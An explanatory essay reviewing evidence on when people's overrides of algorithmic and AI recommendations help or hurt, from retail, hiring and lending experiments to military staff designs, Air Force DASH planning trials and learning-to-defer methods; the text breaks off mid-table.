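*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a car-parts retailer that let merchants override its decision software. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The loss came from established and declining products, but overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing.

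Another study of a car-parts retailer counted right and wrong decisions about which parts each shop should stock. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, the researchers report that managers overrode the software's recommendation about 48% of the time in one product category. Managers made the right decision in 53% of cases, overrode when they probably should not have in 38%, and failed to override when it might have helped in about 10%. These figures imply roughly the following split, which adds up to 101% because of rounding.

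| | Manager accepts | Manager overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | 43% | 38% |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | 10% | 10% |

The managers rejected half of the wrong recommendations and nearly half of the right ones, so they could barely tell right from wrong. Always accepting the recommendation would have been right about 80% of the time. With software that accurate, overriding breaks even only if people are about four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, and the managers were about 1.1 times as likely. This comparison assumes that every unwarranted override replaced a right recommendation, when some may have replaced one mistake with another, but the gap is too large for that assumption to explain all of it.

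Although managers' overrides did poorly overall, they improved decisions about new products and parts with volatile demand, for which past sales were a weak guide. Outside pressure made the overrides worse. Some shops belonged to independent owners, who the managers said seemed more careful with cash and saw the software as a sales ploy. Managers overrode recommendations for these shops no more often than for company-owned ones. But 37% of their overrides for independent shops reduced the stock, compared with 7% for company shops, and they often rejected parts that would probably have sold. A staff officer who overrides a plan to please a powerful subordinate commander may make a similar mistake, and the override rate alone would not show it.

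*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two randomised experiments on overrides at the fashion retailer Zalando. Zalando's algorithm sets discounts, and managers who specialise in one type of clothing can replace them with bigger ones. In both experiments, managers proposed prices as usual, and the company secretly ignored their proposals for some products.

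The first experiment covered only the half of overrides that the company's forecasts rated least promising. Blocking them raised prices by about 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because these products earned little at the managers' prices, and some lost money. The second experiment blocked all overrides on a random selection of products from the whole range. Among products with an override, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. Profit fell when overrides in the higher-rated half were blocked.

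Zalando's managers had useful knowledge of fashion trends that was missing from the software's data, but they applied it crudely, choosing one discount for every country, while the algorithm could set a different price in each. The software's forecasts were good enough to separate the better overrides from the worse ones. A similar filter would be riskier in a military setting. When an officer's override relies on information missing from the software's data, the forecast may rate the override as bad because it doesn't take that information into account.

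Letting people change the software's inputs instead of its outputs may avoid this problem. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a later experiment by Kesavan and other researchers at a US car-parts chain, where people could adjust the forecasts that fed the inventory algorithm. Profit rose by 4.92% on average, with the largest gains for products with high margins, short sales histories or large suppliers. Neither car-parts experiment directly compared adjusting inputs with overriding outputs, so other differences between them may explain why profit fell in one and rose in the other. The same approach could be used in planning. If a pilot reports cloud, an officer could enter the report and ask the software for a new plan, which would let it rework the timing and fuel as well as the sensor.

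### Which forecast adjustments helped

Sales forecasting has a longer record of overrides than most fields, because planners have adjusted computer forecasts by hand for decades. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual demand at four companies and found that adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of them.

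Large adjustments to forecasts tended to improve them, while small ones often made them worse. A planner who doubles a forecast has probably heard about something specific, such as a promotion, whereas one who adds 3% may only be tinkering. Downward adjustments were also much more likely to improve a forecast than upward ones, which the researchers attribute to planners' optimism about sales.

The closest military equivalents are routine estimates, such as fuel use or repair times. A headquarters could check whether its own small and optimistic corrections to these estimates do similar damage.

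### Hiring and lending

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that used a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still hire people with lower ratings, but those who overrode the test more often made worse hires. If managers had mostly been acting on good private information, those who overrode more should have made better hires. However, the firms did not assign discretion at random, so frequent overriders may have differed in other ways.

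Loan evaluators did better in a field experiment by Wang and other researchers, summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. People and an algorithm assessed loan applications together, and the researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. In all four versions, the combination did better than either people or the algorithm alone. The gain increased when evaluators noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's output and overrode it because of them. An officer can look for similar inconsistencies without any private information, for example when software rates a road as impassable but still sends a convoy down it.

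### Final say as a way to win acceptance

Giving a person the final say can also change whether other people act on the result. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks to produce advice about investing in personal loans. An AI model drafted the advice, and bankers could change it before it went out. The bankers significantly changed the type of advice but not its average quality, so their correct and mistaken overrides roughly cancelled out.

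The researchers then gave real customers money to invest, and randomly assigned them advice from the AI alone, joint advice from the AI and a banker, or the same joint advice with a label that mentioned only the banker. Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's advice alone, especially for riskier investments, and were better off as a result. They followed it about as closely when the label left out the AI, which suggests that they did not follow it because they thought a person and an AI together gave better advice. An online follow-up experiment suggested that the reason was emotional trust in the banker.

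When people distrust good advice, a human endorsement can be useful even if it adds no accuracy. But the endorsement would be just as persuasive if the advice were bad. Subordinates may carry out an AI-generated plan more readily once a commander has signed it, which is dangerous if they assume the signature means somebody checked the plan.

A laboratory experiment found a less favourable trade-off. Sele and Chugunova (*Putting a Human in the Loop*, Oxford Law Blogs) asked 292 ETH Zurich students to use short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could choose help from a statistical model or from other people's estimates, and the two were about equally accurate. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the answer unchanged, and seven percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

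The students' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, although the drop was not statistically significant for advice from the model alone. Students were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust these, they tended to make smaller changes. They had only brief profiles and no special knowledge of the people described, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts with new information. It does suggest that a right to override is a poor safeguard against serious errors when nothing helps people recognise them.

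### What the averages across experiments show

The best-known summary is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. That gap would put a typical team at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results.

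According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), teams fell short in decision tasks but made gains when creating content. They did better than either people or the AI alone when people were better than the AI to begin with, and typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. Liu and other researchers had earlier tested people and AI on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the AI had learned from. People might have the most to offer on such examples, but the teams still did not beat the AI alone.

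*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated successor from the same research group, uses a much larger pool. It finds that teams outperform people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fall short of the person or the AI, whichever does better alone, by 0.35. The 95% confidence interval for the shortfall is 0.18 to 0.52, which includes the earlier estimate of 0.23, so the higher figure is not good evidence that teams have become worse. The shortfall has nonetheless persisted with newer generative AI.

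Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* included a test of the AI working alone. The rest can show that people do better with AI, but not whether letting people override the AI works better than the AI alone. An organisation that tests a new system only against its old manual process also can't tell whether overrides help.

These averages also compare each team with whichever party turned out to be better. A headquarters may not know in advance whether its staff or new software is better, and a team can be a reasonable hedge until it finds out. Results varied so widely between studies that the average does not reliably predict how any particular team will perform. About 94% of the variation in the comparison with the better party reflects real differences between studies rather than chance.

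### Where overrides paid

Good overriders do not seem to share an obvious profile. Among the bail judges, the better group did not override less often, and seniority did not predict who belonged to it. The better judges differed from the others in their reasons for overriding. The managers who gave way to shop owners and the judges who reacted to a recent crime overrode for reasons that had little to do with whether the recommendation was right.

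Overrides helped most often where the software had little relevant history, as with new car parts, products with volatile demand and goods whose sales were still growing. But the experiment by Liu and others showed that novelty alone is not enough. A shop manager may know why customers want a new part, while a participant in an experiment may be no better than the AI at interpreting an unfamiliar picture. By the same reasoning, staff facing an unprecedented battle have good reason to doubt that the software will be as accurate as it was before, but the novelty does not make their own guesses more accurate.

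Medical research offers some support for this reading. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat were not measurably justified by how patients respond to treatment. They also cite a study in which AI predictions improved radiologists' decisions on average only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's circumstances.

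In three experiments on predicting demand, described in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they had useful information the algorithm lacked. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they had none.

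Suppose software predicts that a convoy will arrive at 14:00. An officer knows that a bridge is down and expects the convoy at 18:00, but splits the difference and plans for 16:00. The next day the officer has no news, only a hunch that the convoy will take an hour longer than the software predicts, and again splits the difference. The officer has corrected only half of a large error on the first day and probably added a small error to a sound prediction on the second. In the experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced this habit. For the officer, that would mean being told whether the software receives reports about bridges.

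## Assigning roles and authority in a command staff that uses AI

Bail judges and shop managers each dealt with an algorithm mostly alone. In a military headquarters, many people handle a recommendation before anyone acts on it, so someone has to decide which of them may reject which parts of it.

A conventional staff splits its work by function. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025) lists nine numbered sections in a typical US or NATO headquarters. J1 handles personnel, J2 intelligence, J3 current operations, J4 logistics, J5 future plans, and J6 communications and cyber. The other three cover training, budgets and relations with civilian agencies. Planning an operation takes knowledge from several sections, so the headquarters pulls officers from them into a temporary planning team. This team analyses the mission, develops and compares courses of action, and makes a recommendation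 to the commander (Chapa and Cantu, *Human-Machine Planning*, 2025).

Staff work tends to run in sequence, with intelligence informing operations and operations directing logistics. A logistics officer may learn only at the end that a plan needs fuel the force does not have. The process is slow, but it gives officers from several fields a chance to object before the commander sees the plan.

When software does part of a command staff's work, the officers who use its output accept or override its recommendations before the commander sees the plan. Suppose an intelligence officer accepts the software's identification of a target, and a weapons officer accepts the missile it recommends for that target. The commander then receives a plan containing both recommendations and may not know that either came from software.

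### The jobs that AI takes over

Fusing intelligence means combining reports from different sources, such as radar tracks and drone images, into one account of what is where. Matching weapons to targets means choosing an aircraft and a munition that can destroy a given target. Proposing courses of action adds routes, timing and support, such as refuelling and jamming. Drafting orders turns the chosen plan into instructions for units. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*, Jensen expects officers to use the time they save on slides and routine updates to ask "what if" questions about their plans.

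The US Air Force wants an AI staff officer that produces reports, recommendations and first drafts of plans without taking command, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. People keep the power to order lethal force.

Each job produces errors that a different specialist is best placed to notice. An intelligence officer may know that a radar track is a decoy. A weapons officer may know that an infrared seeker cannot detect a target through cloud. An operations officer may notice that a draft order leaves out a no-fire area. A commander who reads only the finished order is unlikely to find the first two mistakes.

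### Three designs for a staff with AI agents

In a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Jensen and Strohmeyer propose three ways to reorganise a staff around *AI agents*, programs that carry out a chain of tasks towards a goal without needing a prompt at each step.

The *networked staff* keeps the familiar sections but shrinks them and gives each its own agent. The agents exchange data directly. For example, a small intelligence team works with its agent on what the enemy might do, and the results go straight to the fires agent, which looks for areas to target and checks them against munitions stocks. Officers review the agents' conclusions in their own field before the commander gets them, so experts can check for errors close to where they start. But the reviews may slow the flow of data, and a mistaken identification can reach the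 fires agent before the intelligence officer has rejected it.

The *relational staff* has the fewest people. Its agents work in clusters, and each cluster covers all the usual staff functions and completes a planning cycle within seconds. A person called a switcher, probably the commander, chooses between the clusters' plans. One cluster might plan a defence that channels the enemy into artillery fire, while another plans an early attack to disrupt the enemy's preparations. The switcher can easily reject a plan because an alternative is ready, but finding a faulty assumption in a plan is harder because agents have replaced the staff sections that would have looked for it. If both clusters rely on the same false report, comparing their plans will not expose it. Jensen and Strohmeyer add that skilled switchers would be scarce, which would make them targets for blackmail and assassination.

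The *adaptive staff* is organised by stage of work (planning, execution and assessment) rather than by function. A small staff works with a planning agent, which passes its output to operations agents. These adjust the plan as supplies, readiness and estimates of the enemy change, and their adjustments feed back into planning. For example, if the commander asks for a defence along a ridge and a river, the staff uses the planning agent to add lessons from past battles, and the operations agents keep the resulting options up to date.

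People in an adaptive staff check the plan repeatedly, but the plan can change after they have checked it. An officer who rejects a river crossing at noon needs to know that the 12:10 version has not restored it. Such a staff would have to carry earlier rejections forward into each new version and freeze one version for the commander's decision.

### How the study compared the designs

Nobody ran a headquarters under any of the three designs in what Jensen and Strohmeyer call wargames. They loaded more than 200 texts on sociology, staff history, and American and Chinese doctrine into Donovan, a Scale AI platform. They then had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work out the designs, list their strengths and weaknesses, and score how each would cope with a Chinese blockade, a campaign of missile and other long-range strikes, and an amphibious landing. About ten experienced officers discussed the models'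 output in each of three workshops.

| Average score | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Firepower strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The adaptive staff's three scores average 4.23, not the published 4.39, so at least one of the published figures is wrong. The adaptive staff ranks first overall with either average. The relational staff scored highest in the landing scenario by these figures, although the study's summary ranks the adaptive staff first in every scenario and Jensen repeats this in Defense One.

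Each design received 90 scores, and the differences between the designs are statistically significant. This shows only that the language models preferred the adaptive staff fairly consistently. The models scored descriptions, so running them more often would not show how a real staff would perform. The published scores also don't cover a traditional staff, so they cannot support the study's claim that smaller staffs produced more viable options faster than traditional ones.

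Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the adaptive design because it can revise plans as conditions change, depends less on a few switchers and offers the enemy no single set of targets. They also give a good argument for the relational design, which leaves more room for human judgment in the tense first days of a blockade. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, that sort of judgment helped prevent escalation when Soviet submarine commanders showed restraint. They still choose the adaptive staff because they expect speed and complexity to matter more over a whole campaign. This is a reasonable hypothesis to test in an exercise, and they call their own results illustrative.

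The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, which CSIS published. Strohmeyer directs agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI and previously ran a series of experiments for the same Pentagon office. Both the office and Scale AI therefore have an interest in military use of AI agents. Scale AI has since called for every major US wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without agents, which would be a much better test than using scores from language models.

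### The DASH experiments

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, gave working tools to serving battle managers, the officers and enlisted specialists who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. In each 2025 round, software teams had about two weeks or less to build tools for one step of the planning process.

The first round, in April 2025, involved identifying which actions towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, are possible, permitted and desirable. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that decisions took about a seventh of the time with the tools, which also generated three times as many valid solutions.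 Errors were about as common as for people alone. Since the battle managers always worked without AI first, practice may account for some of the improvement.

The DASH-2 experiment that summer dealt with matching weapons to targets. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Pentagon's own news story. Each tool therefore produced around 300 solutions per problem, far more than a crew could check. Officers would have to look at the few that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would determine which solutions a person considered. They would not see a good option ranked 200th, and so would not override the software's recommendation in favor of it.

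Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that runs the experiments, gave an example of the round's subtle planning errors in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud over the target. He blamed the short development time and said that some plans needed only a small addition to become viable. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. A headquarters that uses AI to make do with less experienced officers may lose the people who could correct such errors.

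In DASH-3, which began in September 2025, participants from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, while AI tools took less than a minute. The viability rate was 48% for people and 97% for the best tool, but these figures leave several questions unresolved.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, says the organisers deliberately took participants outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the tasks included protecting a drifting Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had an hour, were deliberately put under pressure and used unclassified imitations of their usual networks.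 The 48% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how an experienced joint staff would do on familiar problems.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's aims and tables of weapon performance. The best tools had an advantage because they retained all of it, while people forgot or misremembered parts. But because the briefing was shared and the problems were outside the participants' experience, they had little information that the software lacked and that could justify an override. In a real operation, an officer might know that a tanker crew is exhausted or that a unit's reports tend to arrive late.

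The Air Force itself judged which plans were viable. Ohlund did not say in either published account who the judges were, what standard they applied or whether they knew which plans came from software. If they mostly checked plans against the briefing, the test favoured whichever side remembered the briefing better.

Weather was also largely missing from the simulation. Henley reports that organisers added it by hand, announcing effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the best tool would avoid the cloud error from the previous round.

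DASH-3 compared plans written by people with plans written by software. Its main limitation as evidence on overrides is that it did not measure whether people could tell the software's good plans from its bad ones. The published figures indicate how hard that would be. Suppose a staff replaces every AI plan it rejects with one of its own, and 48% of its own plans work regardless of which AI plans they replace. If 97% of the software's plans work, the staff would have to be about 35 times as likely to reject a plan that would fail as one that would work, just to match the success rate of accepting every AI plan. If 70% of the software's plans work, a ratio of about 2.5 would be enough. A direct test would give staffs a mixture of sound and faulty AI plans and count how many of each they rejected.

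### Joining the tools together

In May 2026, the Air Force ran a larger experiment called MASH, in which tools from different companies worked in sequence. The first identified and categorised what was on the battlefield, the second matched capabilities to it, and the third generated courses of action. A battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* said that one task took 50 minutes to an hour without the tools, and that the crew could finish five or six in that time with them. That is roughly ten minutes a task, including any checking the crew did.

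When AI tools work in a chain, an early error affects every later step. If each of three tools were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 86% of the time. The final plan might look sensible even if its target is a decoy. An officer who has reason to doubt an identification should be able to reject it before the next tool uses it, while only one correction is needed.

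MASH also showed why checking a recommendation and approving it may be different people's jobs. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber operation, but is expected to prepare such options for the general who has that authority. The battle manager may therefore assemble a plan that relies on jamming a satellite link without being qualified to judge that part of it.

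Space Force officers took part in MASH, and one of them led the mixed crew in the DASH round that the Air Force announced in September 2026. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that workload data supported the organisers' view that the two services face similar decision problems. However, a space officer and an air officer with similar workloads may still have different knowledge and notice different mistakes.

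### Experiments in staff colleges

During the 2024–2025 academic year, the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a few students a language model in four of its five planning exercises. Drawing on surveys and the vendor's usage data, Chapa and Cantu report that students used it most in mission analysis, early in the process, when they were looking for new ideas. Those who kept using it later said its answers were better, but they were a small, self-selected group.

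Students also turned to the model more when they worked outside their own field. An Army artillery officer used it eagerly when playing a logistics or information planner, expecting it to be better at basic knowledge than at advanced artillery. People therefore relied on AI most where they were least able to recognise its mistakes, although seeking help with unfamiliar work is sensible. In the largest exercise, where more students worked in their own specialities, they saw less need for the model, often found its output redundant, and tended to ask each other instead.

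Chapa and Cantu recommend requiring teams to bring in AI output at set points, such as mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action and risk assessment. Requiring experts to review the output in their own field would put it in front of the people best able to reject it. The requirement could also waste their time if the output repeats what they already know, as the students found.

A game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 provides a warning about timing. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team that used Donovan, running the language model GPT-4o, as soon as the organisers allowed. Its first plan looked sound but took no account of limited resources. About half an hour into the game, the players realised the plan was flawed, yet one of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the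 delay. A newer model might not have made that mistake, but a player could defer to any model in the same way.

In another War College exercise that month, students drew up a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they were willing to depart from it. But neither they nor the AI considered Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. The right to override the AI could not fix this omission, because there was no recommendation about Taiwan to reject, so someone must also be assigned to ask what the plan leaves out.

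Wilcox and Metcalf call these two cases anecdotal. They advise planners to think about a problem before consulting the AI, and to work without it for a while if they lose their grasp of the plan. This advice is compatible with Chapa and Cantu's fixed checkpoints if the team writes down its own view before each one.

To test how much smaller a staff could become, the US Army Command and General Staff College compared a conventional staff of 14 students with two students using specialised AI agents, according to an account in Small Wars Journal. Both groups worked on mission analysis. The agents sped up mainly text-based work and filled gaps in the pair's expertise, but people still had to check the products for realism and make the final judgments, and two people have much less time and knowledge for that than 14. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes another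 experiment at the college, which used language models to wargame courses of action, playing each plan out against an imagined enemy. If the same model writes a plan and plays the enemy, a false assumption may survive both steps, so a person should be able to reject the enemy's supposed moves as well as the plan.

### Tying human engagement to autonomy

In their proposal for the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano match each of the five levels on their scale to a form of human engagement. The table's last column lists what each level implies for overrides.

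| Level | What the system does | Engagement required | Room for an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Interpret and validate the output | Reject or replace any recommendation |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Question the assumptions and the model's logic | Reject the ranking as well as the options |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Intervene at set points and hold compulsory reviews | Stop or redirect a task under way |
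| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Build in ethical constraints and accountability | Refuse or change the mission settings beforehand |
| 5. High autonomy | Directs its own actions in complex settings | Test before use and set limits in doctrine | Refuse to deploy the system |

The planning tools in DASH and the staff colleges belong mostly to the first two levels. Annett and Giordano warn that at level two the AI's choice and framing of options can narrow people's thinking before they begin to deliberate. The 6,000 solutions in DASH-2 illustrate the risk, because a staff that sees only a shortlist has no say over what the software left out. Someone therefore needs access to the discarded options and time to review a sample.

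The wider SYNTHComm model treats the level of autonomy as adjustable. Riskier missions require deeper human involvement, while urgent ones can allow more autonomy with safeguards. The model includes compulsory human checkpoints at a set level of escalation, understandable outputs, and auditable decision logs. Some missions are both urgent and risky, and the proposal doesn't specify which should take priority. It also assigns engagement to "operators" and "humans" in general, so a headquarters would still have to name the person at each checkpoint.

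### A worked allocation for one planning cell

This invented, untested example shows how a cell that plans air strikes might divide these powers. The cell's software works as a chain, like the tools in MASH. "Hold" means a stop-only override, and "replace" means the person may propose another choice.

| Role | What this person sees | What this person may reject | Where disagreement goes |
|---|---|---|---|
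| Intelligence officer | Source reports, plus the software's identifications and locations | Any identification or location, before weapon matching starts | Cell chief |
| Weapons officer | Accepted targets, weather, weapon stocks and the software's pairings | Any pairing, and may replace it with another available weapon | Cell chief |
| Logistics officer | Fuel, munitions and transport, with each plan's demands | May hold a plan that needs more than the force has | Cell chief |
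| Space and cyber officer | Any part of a plan that uses those capabilities | May hold that part, but cannot authorise it | Cell chief, then the commander who controls the capability |
| Planner | The commander's aims first, then the shortlist and a sample of discarded plans | Any plan on the shortlist, and may replace it with a staff plan | Cell chief |
| Cell chief | The shortlist, with every rejection and hold | May hold the whole shortlist, and may lift a hold once the problem behind it is gone | Commander |
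| Commander | A fixed version of each remaining plan, with unresolved objections and the names of those who made them | Any plan or all of them, and may replace them | Higher headquarters, if a plan exceeds the commander's authority |

Specialists review plans early, when corrections take the least work, and each can reject only what they are trained to judge. The logistics officer can hold a plan but not rewrite it, since knowing that fuel is short isn't enough to decide which target matters most. The planner writes a rough plan before seeing the software's, to reduce the anchoring that hurt the War College team, and also asks what every plan has left out. The cell chief cannot silently drop an objection, and any problem that remains is reported to the commander.

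Suppose the software proposes to attack a mobile radar with an infrared-guided missile. A pilot reports cloud over the target, and the intelligence officer passes the report on. The weapons officer overrides the software's choice of missile and selects a radar-guided one instead. The software builds a new plan around that missile, but the plan needs a tanker aircraft. The logistics officer puts the plan on hold because the only tanker is supporting another mission.

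The planner suggests waiting two hours for the cloud to clear and using the original missile. The intelligence officer objects that the radar will probably have moved by then. The cell chief can check the weather forecast and how often the radar has moved before, but cannot decide whether destroying the radar is worth taking the tanker away from another mission. That depends on the commander's priorities, so the chief sends the commander both options with the objections attached. If the commander diverts the tanker, the log will contain one override by the weapons officer and one hold by the logistics officer, which the commander lifted.

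A two-person cell would have to combine roles. One person could take intelligence and logistics, and the other weapons and planning, with the commander acting as cell chief. The person who accepts an identification would still not be the one who builds a plan on it. But the two might not know enough about space or cyber operations to judge those parts of a plan, so the cell would need to have a specialist on call and hold any plan that used those capabilities until the specialist had looked at it.

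## Choosing which cases a person should decide

The planning cell described above puts every recommendation in front of a specialist, which works only while the specialists can keep up. *Deferral* reduces their workload by sending people only the cases on which the AI is likely to do worse than they would. In the other cases, the AI's answer stands and nobody can override it. In a command staff, for example, an identification could go into the plan without an intelligence officer checking it, but the commander would still approve the plan, so software would not be ordering a strike.

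### Setting the threshold

An organisation first needs past cases with known answers. It groups them by the AI's stated confidence and counts how often the AI was right in each group, because software that reports 99% confidence may be right only 90% of the time. (Software is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches its success rate.) People then decide the same cases without seeing the AI's answers. Any group in which they do better than the AI is a candidate for deferral to a person.

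Suppose 1,000 cases fall into three groups, and the person is right 85% of the time in all of them.

| AI's accuracy | Cases | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 594 | 510 |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 170 |
| 65% | 200 | 130 | 170 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **904** | **850** |

The AI alone gets 904 cases right and the person alone gets 850. Sending only the last group to the person gets 944 right (594 + 180 + 170). Sending the middle group as well would double the person's workload and lower the total to 934.

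A reviewer who checked all 1,000 recommendations could also reach 944 correct decisions, but only by making 40 more correct overrides than false ones. To reach that total, a reviewer who caught 60% of the AI's 96 errors could reject no more than about 2% of its right answers. Deferral achieves the same total with a person reviewing only a fifth of the cases.

The threshold also has to fit the time people have. If the staff can handle only 100 cases, they should all come from the last group, which would bring the total to about 924. If the staff can handle 300, the extra 100 reviews should go to random checks of the AI's work rather than to deciding middle-group cases, where the person is less accurate than the AI.

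An AI's low confidence justifies deferral only if the person is likely to do better. If the last 200 cases were images too blurred for anyone to read, and the person got 60% of them right compared with the AI's 65%, deferring them would lose ten correct answers. *Predict Responsibly*, the 2017 paper in which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the term "learning to defer", gives the example of an AI that is poor at detecting a type of melanoma that lacks pigment. The doctor is even worse at it, so the AI should decide despite its low confidence.

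*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining two parties' calibrated confidence estimates will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule in effect always follows the same party. The theorem allows one party to pick out only "obvious" cases, but high confidence does not make a case obvious. An organisation therefore has to measure how its own people and software perform on the same cases.

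### Training the AI to defer

Earlier methods let a model decline to answer for a fixed penalty per case, which treated the person taking over as equally reliable on every case. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the person's actual error on each case. The simplest version of their method adds two thresholds to an existing yes-or-no model. The model answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and leaves everything in between to the person. Training picks the thresholds that give the best results for the whole system. A more flexible version also uses the details of the case, since a doctor may be better at diagnosing one illness than another even when the AI is equally confident about both.

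Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give. If the aim is to make as few errors as possible, the best rule is to defer whenever

probability that the AI's best answer is right ≤ probability that the person is right

Nobody knows these probabilities for a new case, so the model learns from past cases that record both the correct answer and the person's. It divides 100% between its possible answers and "defer", and training minimises

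−log(share given to the correct answer) − *m* × log(share given to "defer")

where *m* is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The model therefore learns to favour "defer" on the kinds of case that the person tends to get right. In the example above, a fully trained model would give "defer" 46% in the last group and its own best answer 35%, so it would defer. In the middle group its best answer would get 49%, so it would answer.

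Training both choices together also lets a small model specialise in cases the person finds hard. Mozannar and Sontag compared joint training with a method that models the AI's and the person's reliability separately, then gives each case to whichever looks more reliable. They used photographs of ten kinds of object and simulated a typical human annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. Joint training gave 96.3% accuracy and the separate models 95.1%, about the same as the annotator alone. They had human answers for only 5,000 training images, so they used those to predict where people would err on the other 50,000. A headquarters is unlikely to have even 5,000 comparable decisions with known answers, except perhaps for routine tasks such as identifying vehicles.

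Deferral can concentrate errors on one group of people. In another of their tests, on detecting offensive tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than others, by a gap of 0.226. The gap widened to 0.449 when the system compared confidence to decide which tweets to defer to a simulated person, even though that person treated both groups almost equally. A military user would need to count errors separately for each region and type of vehicle, because the overall score could improve while mistakes about civilians increased in one place.

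Newer methods choose among several people. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a consultation fee to each expert's expected error and picks the expert with the lowest total. A headquarters with one space officer could set a high fee for that officer. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) includes a version that leaves an existing model unchanged and trains only the routing, which would suit a staff that buys software it can't retrain.

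Most of these methods assume that the person's accuracy stays constant all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also tracks how many cases the person has already handled. Suppose the person in the 1,000-case example scores 85% on the first 100 hard cases and 60% on the next 100. The AI should then decide the second hundred itself, because it gets 65% of them right. The method beat earlier ones on several sets of images, but the tests simulated fatigue as a short warm-up followed by a decline, with no recovery during the session, so a real staff would have to measure how its own officers tire.

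### Dividing the work in a fact-checking experiment

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used an experiment to find the best division of work and then tested it on new people. In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o and earned a bonus for each right answer. They could search the web, which the AI could not.

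People did better than the AI only when the AI's estimate of the chance that a statement was true fell between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better by copying the AI. When the estimate was 50%, the AI's answer was no better than a coin toss, and people were right 62% of the time.

In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. The table adds the AI working alone.

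| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No AI estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
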